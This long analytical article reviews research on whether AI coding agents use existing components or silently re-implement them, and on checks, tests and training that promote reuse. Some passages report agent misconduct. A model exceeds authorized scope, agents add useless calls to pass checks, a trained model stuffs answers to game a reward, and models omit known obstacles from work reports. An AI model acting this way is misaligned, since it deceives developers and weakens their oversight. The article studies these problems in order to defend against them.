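The AI companies' own announcements don't show whether naming the component is enough. Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 covers 14 tests, from programming to robotics, and none of them measures whether the model uses a component that a developer specified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims substantial improvements in understanding what users intend. Its evidence includes a test of whether a model goes beyond what the user authorized when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

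That is a large improvement in respecting a limit, but using a specified component is a different requirement. A model that copies `format_currency` into `billing/invoice.py` leaves the component unused without touching anything it was forbidden to touch, so it could still score perfectly on a test of authorized scope. The published FrontierCode scores for the two Gemini 4 models don't report the use of specified components separately either.

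The best related evidence on a recent strong model is still the marker-comment experiment, in which Claude Opus 5 broke a short, direct rule in more than a fifth of sessions. A test with real components would not be hard to run. Researchers could take the RepoReuse tasks, replace the encouragement with an order to call each listed function, and record which functions the new code uses.

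## Whether duplicated code matters when the tests pass

The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria would reject working code that sends only the first line of a warning through the shared function. Many other programmers would accept it, because programmers disagree about how much harm duplicated code does.

Critics of duplication say that developers must find and correct each copy separately, and that any copy they miss diverges from the original. They add that reviewers may never have noticed the copy. Defenders reply that experienced programmers sometimes copy code on purpose, and that a badly designed shared function can cause more trouble than a few copies. A newer argument is that AI makes later clean-up so easy that duplication hardly matters.

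### Faults in forgotten copies

Researchers call similar pieces of code *clones*. The best evidence that clones cause errors is much older than coding agents. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009), in *Do Code Clones Matter?*, searched five programs for groups of near-identical code. Where the copies in a group differed, they asked the program's developers whether the difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault:

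```
groups of clones                       1,427
  copies differed                        724
    difference was accidental            203
      difference was a fault             107
```

About half of the accidental differences were faults. Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused errors that users could see. In one case, a developer had added a check for a missing list to one function but not to its nearly identical copy, which could still crash.

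Only 7.5 percent of all the groups contained a confirmed fault, so most clones did no known harm. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted unclear cases as harmless. But the study doesn't show how many faults the same programs would have had without the clones.

In one of the five programs, written in Cobol, only 10 percent of the differences were accidental, compared with 29 to 37 percent in the other four. Its developers routinely searched for duplicates as part of maintenance. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, found faults in 17 percent of the near-copies in three Java programs, but the developers had changed most of these copies together. The researchers describe the link between near-copies and faults as weak, and suggest that the developers' awareness of the copies may be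 the reason.

If knowing about duplicated code protects a project, a silent re-implementation is about the worst kind of copy. A developer who told the model to call `format_currency` will assume it did and has no reason to look for a second version. However, neither study measured copies of this kind. In most of the programs, Juergens and colleagues looked for stretches of at least ten similar statements. Their tool would have missed a one-line price expression, and probably a longer function that a model had rewritten in its own way.

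### Redundancy in agents' pull requests

Agents may also duplicate code more often than people do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared pull requests by agents with pull requests by people. A *pull request* is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review before they merge it, which means adding it to the project. The researchers expected models to rewrite existing logic in a new form instead of pasting it, so they compared functions by meaning:

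1. List the functions in the project before the change, and the new functions that the change adds. Leave out any that it only moved or renamed.
2. Use a model to turn each function into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Functions that do similar things should have similar embeddings.
3. Compare each new function with every existing one by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
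4. Keep the highest value as the score for the whole pull request.

```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

score = max over new functions f and existing functions g
        of cos(embedding of f, embedding of g)
```

Suppose a pull request adds two functions. The first function's closest match in the existing code scores 0.25. The second is almost the same as an existing price formatter and scores 0.90. The pull request gets the higher score, 0.90. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum instead of the average because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later.

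On 617 pull requests to a single Python project, crewAI, agents averaged a score of 0.2867 and people 0.1532. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that agents duplicated nearly twice as much code. The score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of functions in a pull request. If every new function had a 10 percent chance of closely matching an existing one, a pull request with one function would score high 10 percent of the time, and one with five functions 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Huang and colleagues don't report how many functions each group added.

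The averages are also very low for scores based on the best match in a whole project. Many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions. If so, part of the gap could be due to agents adding functions more often. Agents scored higher than people in the middle of the range, from 0.3 to 0.8, but the researchers don't report how many of those matches were real duplicates.

The score can also miss duplication. In the invoice example, the copied formatting is one line inside `invoice_line`, which has a different purpose from `format_currency`, so the two functions' embeddings may not be very similar. The result reasonably suggests that agents' functions overlapped more with existing code in this one project, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Ma and colleagues also found that agents duplicated existing logic, but they had no human programmers for comparison.

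### Whether reviewers notice

Huang and colleagues also ran review comments through a program that classifies emotions, this time using 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible code may make reviewers less vigilant and let duplication accumulate unnoticed.

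The emotions in review comments don't show whether reviewers noticed the duplicated code. A reviewer who writes "please call `format_currency` here" has noticed the copy, but the classifier would presumably label the comment neutral. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a program. The classifier learned from general English and could misread technical discussion, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Most importantly, they measured emotions across many projects but redundancy only in crewAI, so the results don't show how reviewers reacted to the redundant changes. A better test would take pull requests that definitely duplicate a function and check whether any reviewer mentioned the original and whether the copy was still there after merging.

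There are better reasons to think that duplicated code gets through review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. If nobody read a change, any duplicate in it would have gone unnoticed. When people do comment, they mostly discuss things other than duplication. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The largest group, 38.5 percent, concerned whether the code worked correctly and what it should do, followed by style and formatting at 10.3 percent.

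Reviewers don't necessarily read human work more closely. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it. People intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests. When they did, they often explained the project's conventions or context, the kind of knowledge a reviewer needs to spot a duplicate.

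Reviewers also say they are more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Of these, 64.9 percent reported trusting AI-written pull requests less at first, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving them. People may act differently when they are busy, but these answers don't fit the idea that plausible code puts reviewers at ease.

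Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Cut?* that reviewers delete a notable portion of AI-generated code before merging. The researchers trained a model to predict which functions reviewers would delete. Given one function that reviewers deleted and one that they kept, the model rated the deleted one as more likely to be deleted about 87 percent of the time. A tool like this could direct attention to suspicious functions, although duplication is only one of several reasons reviewers delete functions.

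### Code that grows by copying

A single copied expression rarely matters much, so the critics' case is stronger if copies accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps extending its own program. Each of the 36 problems starts with a small specification and adds requirements over several stages, for a total of 196 stages. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests, and it starts each stage with the existing code but no record of earlier conversations.

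The researchers measured duplication as part of a score called *verbosity*:

```
verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines of code
```

A set of 137 rules identifies the wasteful lines. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 50 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10) / 200, or 0.35.

Verbosity rose in 75.5 percent of the runs. Nearly all of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96 percent while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches instead of writing a helper function.

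The agents' programs had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for 473 public Python projects, and only 18 of those projects exceeded the agents' average. Orlanski and colleagues also report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast in the agents' programs as in the public projects. That comparison is weaker because each stage adds a whole feature to an agent's program, while the steps between sampled versions of a human project could be almost any size.

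A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Most models' code still got worse from stage to stage.

SlopCodeBench is good evidence that agents accumulate duplicated code, but it doesn't show how much harm the duplication does. From the first stage to the last, the share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 percent, and the average cost per stage more than doubled. Untidy code may have made the later stages harder, but those stages also had more features to fit together. Researchers could separate these effects by starting agents at the same stage with two versions of the same working program, one tidy and one with duplicated code.

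Studies of real projects don't settle the question either. Xia (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed contributions to 182 projects after merging. Developers changed agents' code about as often as human code overall, but more of the changes to agents' code were corrections. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by contrast, reports that developers mostly changed AI-written files to extend them and human-written files to fix bugs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that on several measures, quality and maintenance varied more among agents than between agents and people. These comparisons cover all of the agents' code, duplicated or not, so duplication may have little to do with the differences.

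### When copying is good design

The best-known objection to treating every copy as a mistake is *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful* (Kapser and Godfrey, 2008), which describes eleven patterns of cloning and gives reasons for each. In Linux, for example, developers who needed a driver for a new disk controller copied the driver for a similar one, because changing the original would have meant retesting it on old hardware, which is slow and difficult. They also recorded which file they had copied, so later maintainers could trace the chain of copies.

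A shared function also makes every caller depend on the same code. Kapser and Godfrey cite a web application whose developers removed a lot of duplication and then had to test far more of the system for a single change. Banks sometimes copy code so that an error in one product can't spread to another.

To find out how common good clones are, one of the two researchers rated samples from Apache, a web server, and Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program. The remaining clones in each sample were neutral:

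| Program | Clones sampled | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | short and long | 71% | 14% |
| Apache | long only | 42% | 39% |
| Gnumeric | short and long | 33% | 57% |
| Gnumeric | long only | 46% | 42% |

According to the paper's summary, "as many as 71%" of the clones could be beneficial, which is the highest of the four results. For the last sample, the paper gives 57 percent, but its categories add up to only 33 good clones out of 71. The higher figure seems to include eight clones that the researcher rated neutral. The percentages are rough because one person made all the judgments, but they show that a sensible programmer can defend many clones.

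Kapser and Godfrey's criteria count against the copied price formatter, though. In their view, a clone is more likely to be good when each copy deals with a separate outside system, such as two different databases, because those systems change independently. Clones of a program's internal concepts are more likely to be harmful because they usually have to change together. How a company prints its prices is an internal concept, and a correction for refunds should apply everywhere.

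In *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, Godfrey and Kapser (2021) recommend judging a clone by the developer's intent, the likely risk and the plans for managing it. When a model silently rewrites a component it was told to use, the developer wanted the existing code reused and has no plan for keeping the copies consistent.

### The wrong shared function

The programmer Sandi Metz argues in *The Wrong Abstraction* that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction". An *abstraction* here is shared code that replaces several similar pieces of code. In her account, a programmer sensibly moves duplicated code into one function. Later, someone needs almost the same behavior and adds a parameter with a condition. Others do the same until the function is hard to understand and easy to break.

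This could well happen to `format_currency`:

```python
def format_currency(cents, currency="USD", whole_units=False,
                    hide_symbol=False, for_email=False):
```

Metz recommends copying the function's code back into each place that calls it, deleting whatever that caller doesn't need, and then looking for a better shared function. She thinks programmers put this off because they don't want to waste the effort that went into the old function.

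SlopCodeBench suggests that agents have this problem as well. Besides verbosity, Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

```
weight of a function = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths
          / weight of all functions
```

A function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160. If the rest of the program consists of two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, each weighs 20, and erosion is the large function's share of the total weight, 160 / 200, or 0.8. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs. Agents therefore tended to add conditions to functions that were already too complicated, as well as to duplicate code, so telling them to reuse more could make those functions even more complicated.

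But Metz is describing a function that has already gone wrong, whereas the original `format_currency` does one thing in one line. Her remedy also works best when the code does call the shared function, because a developer can then search for the callers and separate them one by one. That search would miss re-implementations. If a developer isn't sure whether a function should be shared, calling it is usually easier to reverse than re-implementing it.

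### Whether clean-up has become cheap

Even a harmful copy may not be worth preventing if an agent can remove it later for a few dollars. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example of how cheap large changes have become. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly 31 cents per original line. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so it has an interest in the story, but the translated program passed Bun's full test suite on six platforms and now runs inside Claude Code.

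At that price, cost is no longer a good reason to leave a known duplicate in place, because merging two versions of a function is a far smaller job than translating Bun.

Finding an unknown duplicate is a different task. Throughout the Bun project, the agents worked from lists, first of 1,448 files to translate, then of about 16,000 compiler errors, and then of 972 test files with failures. A working copy of `format_currency` causes no compiler error and fails no test, so it never appears on such a list. The translation also followed the original structure closely, so duplicates in the Zig code would have carried over into Rust. Sumner mentions that some later runs were meant to remove duplicated code, but he doesn't say how many duplicates they found or missed.

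Merging copies also carries risk, because code that looks alike can behave differently. Two price formatters, for example, could differ in some small way that another part of the program relies on. The translation from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known errors despite a test suite with more than a million checks, and most of the errors came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a check ran in every version of the Zig program, but the Rust compiler removed it from release versions.

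AI can also help with the search. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were better than traditional tools at recognizing differently written code that does the same thing. Current models are presumably better. But recognizing that two functions match is easier than finding the pair, since a project with 10,000 functions has nearly 50 million possible pairs. Embeddings like those of Huang and colleagues could reduce these to a short list for a model to examine.

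*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that agents asked to audit their own changes found only 35.5 percent of the unneeded code, and that about a third of what they marked as unneeded was needed. Duplicated code is different, because it often does something the program needs. But it may be even harder to find, since the agents only had to examine a change they had just made, while a hidden copy could be anywhere in the project.

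Easy clean-up therefore works well for duplicates that developers know about, including any listed in the model's final message. It helps much less with duplicates that nobody has noticed, which can go on producing wrong output until someone finds them.

### Components that act as safeguards

A copy can do harm from the first day if the original component enforces a rule about security, accessibility or the law, because a model that writes its own version may leave the rule out. Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that a copy does no harm until someone changes the original, which is true of a price formatter.

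Here is a hypothetical example. The billing program has a function that returns only the invoices a user is allowed to see:

```python
def invoices_for(user):
    return [i for i in load_invoices()
            if i.customer_id == user.customer_id]
```

A developer asks for a page of overdue invoices and tells the model to use `invoices_for`. The model instead writes:

```python
def overdue_page(user, today):
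    return [i for i in load_invoices() if i.due_date < today]
```

The test data contains a single customer with three invoices, two of them overdue. The function returns those two, so the test passes. In real use, it returns every customer's overdue invoices. Each customer who opens the page can then see what the others owe, and fixing the code later won't undo that disclosure.

The same thing could happen with a shared button that works from the keyboard and gives screen readers a label. A model could build a clickable box that looks identical and passes a test that clicks it with a mouse, but some blind customers couldn't pay their invoices. Or suppose the program's email function skips people who have withdrawn consent to advertising. Code that contacts the mail server directly would still send them advertisements, possibly in breach of the law.

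A careful model might copy the rule too, so that nothing goes wrong at first. As with the price formatter, a later correction could miss the copy, but here that would do more harm. If the developer later changes `invoices_for` to exclude employees who have left a customer's company, those former employees will still be able to see the company's invoices through the copy.

Duplicating a safety check can be good. Kapser and Godfrey found 12 small clones in Apache that checked whether a command was safe to run in its current context. They rated these clones as good because repeating the check made it obvious to readers that each function was sensitive. A project can repeat a check in many places and still be safe, as long as every place that needs the check has it.

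It isn't clear how often agents bypass safeguards in practice. Xia found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses than human contributions did, but a weakness can have many causes unrelated to an existing component. A benchmark could measure bypassing directly by telling agents to use functions like `invoices_for` and testing their code with data from several customers.

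## What makes code assistants comply in practice

A team that keeps finding copies of `format_currency` in its agents' code can write better instructions, check the code automatically, use a model trained to follow such instructions, or do all three. People disagree about which deserves the most effort. If vague prompts cause most failures, better instructions should be enough. But *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) argues that agents often break even clear rules, so a program should enforce them. Training would save developers both jobs, but most can't train the models they use.

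### Better instructions

Instructions are the cheapest remedy and have the best evidence on reuse itself. A short list of functions more than doubled reuse in RepoReuse, and annotations that specified every component improved the pages of all eight models in TaoD2C-Bench. For other kinds of rule, direct wording worked better than conditional wording, and agents almost never opened rule files that the harness hadn't loaded. A line in the context file that takes all this into account might be:

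> Format every amount of money with `format_currency(cents)` from `billing/money.py`. It takes whole cents and returns text such as `$1,234.50`.

The line gives the function's location, input and output, so the agent can call it without opening the file. It adds about 40 tokens to each prompt. A project with ten shared functions can include a line for each, but one with a thousand probably can't.

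The main limit of instructions is that the developer can't tell from them whether the agent complied. In Sharma's experiment, GPT-5.2 had the project's rules in its prompt for all 300 tasks, yet automatic checks found at least one violation in a third of its finished changes.

### Turning rules into checks

ContextCov is Sharma's system for turning the rules in a context file into programs that check an agent's work. It does this in four steps:

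1. **Extract the rules.** The system splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own.
2. **Sort them.** A model decides whether each rule concerns commands, source code, the structure of the project, or a design principle that takes judgment to apply.
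3. **Write the checks.** A coding agent writes a short Python program for each rule of the first three kinds. For a design principle, it writes criteria for a language model to apply.
4. **Run them.** The system blocks forbidden commands before they run and parses the code for other violations. It sends the agent an error message that identifies the broken rule and, for source code, the file and line. Design principles produce only warnings.

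Developers can read and edit the checks before using them. The Python checks run without a language model, so the same code always gets the same result.

This system would have trouble with the rule "Format all money with `format_currency`" because a program can't easily tell which numbers are money, even though it can easily find calls to the function. The system also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It would turn "Use pnpm" into a project-wide ban on three rival JavaScript package installers. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms because developers can correct them by making the rule more precise.

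He tested ContextCov on bug reports from 12 Python projects. The reports were older than context files, so a model wrote an `AGENTS.md` for each project from its existing guidelines and settings. GPT-5.2 then worked on each task in OpenCode three times, once with only the context file, once with the file plus criticism from Claude Opus 4.5, and once with the file plus ContextCov's checks. With either kind of feedback, it had up to five rounds to correct its work.

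| Measure | Context file only | With criticism | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The same checks that gave the agent feedback also produced the 88.3 percent score, so the score isn't an independent measure of whether the agent followed the context file. The agent had several chances to satisfy those checks with ContextCov but never saw them under the other conditions. The result does show that an agent can usually correct a violation that a program reports to it.

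Sharma also had the Opus 4.5 critic review the finished changes against the context file. It found no violations in 30.1 percent of the changes made with ContextCov and 29.2 percent of those made with the context file alone, practically no difference. He suggests that the critic flags different things from those the checks enforce. That may be right, but the similar results could also mean that the checks cover only part of what the files require.

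The 50.3 percent figure for criticism is doubtful. The paper reports that the automatic checks and the critic both found 151 of these changes without violations and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different methods are unlikely to give exactly the same results, so one set of figures may be a mistake. Sharma's conclusion that criticism from a model makes compliance worse is therefore unreliable.

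The checks also raised false alarms. They reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code, and people who examined a sample of 384 found that about one in six was not a real violation. A false alarm can use up one of the agent's rounds or make it change good code. Still, the agent solved 13 more tasks with the checks than without them, so they probably did little harm overall. The checks made the average task 29 percent longer.

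Sharma doesn't report rules about reuse separately. All the violations that remained with ContextCov concerned source code, not commands or project structure. A rule about `format_currency` would probably count as a source-code rule, so compliance with it could be lower than 88.3 percent.

### A check for one component

The instruction to use `format_currency` in `invoice_line` is easier to check than a general rule about money, because it specifies which function to examine. A check could work like this:

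```
check(changed_files):
    errors = []

    for file in changed_files, except billing/money.py:
        for function in definitions(parse(file)):
            if function.name == "format_currency":
                errors.add(file, function.line,
                  "Delete this function and import format_currency
                   from billing/money.py.")

    target = find_function("billing/invoice.py", "invoice_line")
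    if no call in target leads to format_currency in billing/money.py:
        errors.add("billing/invoice.py", target.line,
          "invoice_line must call format_currency
           from billing/money.py.")

    return errors

repeat up to 5 times:
    errors = check(changed_files)
    if errors is empty: accept the change and stop
    send errors to the agent and wait for its correction

give the change and any remaining errors to the developer
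```

If `invoice_line` contains its own formatting expression, it produces the second error. Defining a local function named `format_currency` produces both errors, because the call inside `invoice_line` then resolves to the wrong definition. The version the developer asked for produces neither error.

Some bad code still passes. Suppose that invoices also have to show tax, and that the agent writes:

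```python
from billing.money import format_currency

def money_text(cents):
    return "${:,.2f}".format(cents / 100)

def invoice_line(name, cents, tax):
    format_currency(cents)
    return f"{name}: {money_text(cents)} + {money_text(tax)} tax"
```

The copy has a new name, so the first part of the check misses it. The second part finds a call to the right function, even though the code never uses the result. The check can also reject good code, such as the earlier version that calls `format_currency` through `price_row`.

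The earlier trick of making `format_currency` return `TEST` exposes both faults, and a developer can turn it into a permanent test:

```python
from billing.invoice import invoice_line

def test_invoice_uses_shared_formatter(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr("billing.invoice.format_currency",
                        lambda cents: "TEST")
    assert invoice_line("Desk lamp", 123450, 9876) == \
        "Desk lamp: TEST + TEST tax"
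```

Here `monkeypatch`, a feature of the testing tool pytest, replaces the function only while the test runs. The agent's code still prints `$1,234.50` and `$98.76`, so the test fails. Code that defines its own local `format_currency` would pass, because `monkeypatch` would replace that function instead, so a developer needs both the check and the test. The test also fails correct code that imports the whole `money` module and calls `money.format_currency(cents)`, so the error message should specify the expected import.

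### Hooks, lint rules and duplicate detectors

A *hook* is a command that other software runs automatically at a fixed point. A harness can run one after each edit or when the agent tries to finish, and version control software can run one before it saves a commit. A hook is a good place for the check above because the check then runs whether or not the model follows the rule. Running the check after every edit gives earlier feedback than running it at the end, but it may report errors in code that the agent hasn't finished.

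A linter suits standing rules that apply throughout a project. Sharma mentions ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep as existing tools and notes that developers have to configure them by hand. A lint rule can forbid the usual alternative instead of requiring a call. A rule against the formatting code `,.2f` outside `billing/money.py` would find `money_text` in any file, without needing to identify which functions print money. But it would also wrongly flag `f"{weight:,.2f} kg"` and miss a price that the agent assembled from whole dollars and remaining cents.

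Duplicate detectors search a project for similar stretches of code, so they can find copies of components that no rule covers. Many of them compare sequences of symbols and report matches above a minimum length. A low minimum produces many trivial matches, while a high one misses short copies like the one in `invoice_line`.

Each check takes some work to write and maintain. If someone renames `format_currency`, the check will still require a function that no longer exists. A team will probably want checks only for the components that matter most.

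### Training models to use existing components

Hai and colleagues tried to train reuse directly. They collected functions from 1,555 popular code projects, together with the existing components each one used, and trained four models on about 150,000 examples. In each example, the model saw the components and learned to write a function that used them. They then measured the reuse rate on RepoExec with two kinds of prompt, one containing the full code of the components and one containing only their first lines:

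| Model | Full code, before | Full code, after | First lines, before | First lines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 48.22% | 61.66% | 44.54% | 70.30% |
| StarCoder | 58.67% | 69.80% | 56.67% | 71.48% |
| StarCoder2 | 60.57% | 69.76% | 53.49% | 73.98% |
| CodeLlama-13b-Python | 62.26% | 68.89% | 62.67% | 73.19% |

Reuse rose in every case, so the tendency to leave components out can be reduced. Correctness hardly changed when the prompt contained the full code. StarCoder solved 29.43 percent of the problems, up from 28.08 percent, and CodeLlama improved by 0.2 points. Correctness improved somewhat more when the prompt contained only the first lines.

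After training, all four models reused more when they saw only the first lines than when they saw the full code. Similarly, in RepoReuse, a list of functions produced far more reuse than their source code. Here the two prompts did not differ in any sentence encouraging reuse, which makes it a little more plausible that seeing function bodies leads a model to write its own version. However, only a small part of the training data used the short format, and these models are much weaker than current ones.

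The experiment has two other weaknesses. It compared the trained models only with the originals, so additional practice with Python may explain some of the gain. Every component in a RepoExec prompt belongs in the reference solution, so a model could score well by using all of them, without learning to choose the right component from a real project.

Hai and colleagues also tested feedback without any training. They gave three models the error messages from their failed solutions and asked for corrections, up to three times. GPT-3.5 improved from solving 27.04 percent of the problems to 41.97 percent, and WizardCoder from 34.37 to 42.54 percent. The researchers report that both models also increased their reuse of the supplied components by over 7 percent. CodeLlama-13b-Python solved no more problems than before.

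Those error messages reported wrong results, never that a model had ignored a component. The models may have started using a helper because it handled a case their own code got wrong. A working re-implementation produces no error message, so this kind of feedback can't fix the problem in the invoice example.

### Rewards for following instructions

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for following an instruction whenever a program can check the result. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether a model trained this way also follows new kinds of instruction. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to follow constraints on written answers, such as a maximum number of sentences. The training used 25 types of constraint from IFEval, an older benchmark, and 29 that the researchers wrote themselves.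 They then tested the model on IFBench, their new benchmark, which has 58 types that weren't in the training data.

The score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives a rise from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, but its tables list those figures for different models.) Much of the improvement carried over to the new constraints in IFBench, although the model still failed on them more than half the time.

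How well the training carried over depended on the constraint. Leaving out all constraints on length or required words lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on capital letters or format made almost no difference. Training also worked better with several constraints per request than with one. None of these constraints involved calling existing code, and calling a project's function differs more from them than they differ from one another.

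The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the model was asked to work out the most profitable price for a shop's flowers and to include certain words in its answer. It filled the answer with those words, repeated over and over.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second model that rated the whole answer. An answer that met its constraints earned an extra point if the rating was high and lost half a point if it wasn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30. In this run, protecting answer quality removed most of the gain on new constraints.

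A similar reward for reuse would change the earlier example in which a model writes eight working versions of `invoice_line`, two of which call `format_currency`. With a reward based only on tests, every version had an advantage of zero. Suppose that a version now earns one point for passing the tests and another for calling the function:

```
average score       = (6 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 1.25
advantage of a copy = 1 − 1.25            = −0.25
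advantage of a call = 2 − 1.25            = +0.75
```

Training would now make calls to `format_currency` more likely. But a useless call would also earn two points, much like repeating the required words. It would be safer to award the second point only if changing the function changes the output, as in the test above. If none of the eight versions called the function, they would all score the same again and the model would learn nothing. Naming the function in the training prompts would make it more likely that at least one version calls it.

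A company or university that has its own model can afford this kind of training. The runs by Pyatkin and colleagues took about a day on eight graphics processors. A developer who pays for access to someone else's model usually has to wait for its maker to do the training.

### Reporting an obstacle

An agent that can't use the specified component, for instance because `billing/money.py` is missing, should say so. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The system card covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

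According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, and additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. That is encouraging for developers, who can add such an instruction themselves:

> If you can't use a function that these rules require, name it in your final message and explain what stopped you.

A developer who learns that the file is missing may be able to restore it in a minute, but the agent can only write a substitute.

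Strict checks make disclosure more important. In the earlier yen example, a check that requires `format_currency` could lead the agent to add a useless call. A better system would let the agent stop, explain the problem and leave the decision to the developer. The explanation shouldn't make the check pass automatically, since the agent could use it as an excuse to ignore the component.

An agent doesn't have to stop work over every obstacle. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop and ask if something blocks it, the task changes a lot, or the user has to make a decision. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. With such a tool, an agent could ask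 about yen while it finishes the rest of the invoice. The advice comes from the model's maker, and the article doesn't report a test of it.

### Practices ranked by evidence

Only some of these practices have been through experiments that measured the use of existing components. The first table ranks those, with the best-supported practice at the top:

| Practice | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
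| Name the component, or list the available ones with their locations | Scores for choosing the right component rose from 57 to 76 on average across eight models (Shi and colleagues). One model's reuse rate rose from 30 to 68 percent (Ma and colleagues). | Many errors remained, and the list came with encouragement |
| Train the model on code that uses supplied components | Reuse rose by 7 to 13 points in four models that saw the full code (Hai and colleagues) | Old models, and no irrelevant components in the prompts |
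| Return error messages from failed tests | Reuse rose in two models (Hai and colleagues) | No effect on copies that work |

The second table ranks practices that researchers tested on other instructions. They may well work for components too, but the size of the effect could be quite different:

| Practice | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put the rule in a file that the harness loads | Agents opened unloaded rule files in only 12 of 347 runs (Yang and colleagues) | Loading a rule doesn't ensure that the agent follows it |
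| Tell the agent exactly which rule it broke | Agents corrected 58 of 62 failures to run required checks (Yang and colleagues). Changes without violations rose from 67 to 88 percent (Sharma). | Sharma used the same checks for feedback and scoring |
| State the rule directly, without a condition | Compliance was higher in all four combinations of model and harness (Tsuchida and colleagues) | One sentence per wording, and chance could explain one of the four differences |
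| Reward the model for following checkable instructions | The score on new constraints rose from 26 to 45 percent (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Answers got worse in other ways |
| Tell the agent to report obstacles | Fewer omissions in Codex (OpenAI) | The company tested its own product |

The check for `invoice_line`, the test that replaces `format_currency` and the lint rule against `,.2f` appear in neither table, because none of these studies tested them with agents. It is easy to predict whether each would reject a given piece of code, but not how often an agent would respond with a proper call instead of a workaround. A team could start by naming its shared components in a file that the harness loads, which takes minutes. It could then add checks for functions like `invoices_for`, where a single silent replacement could expose customers' data.
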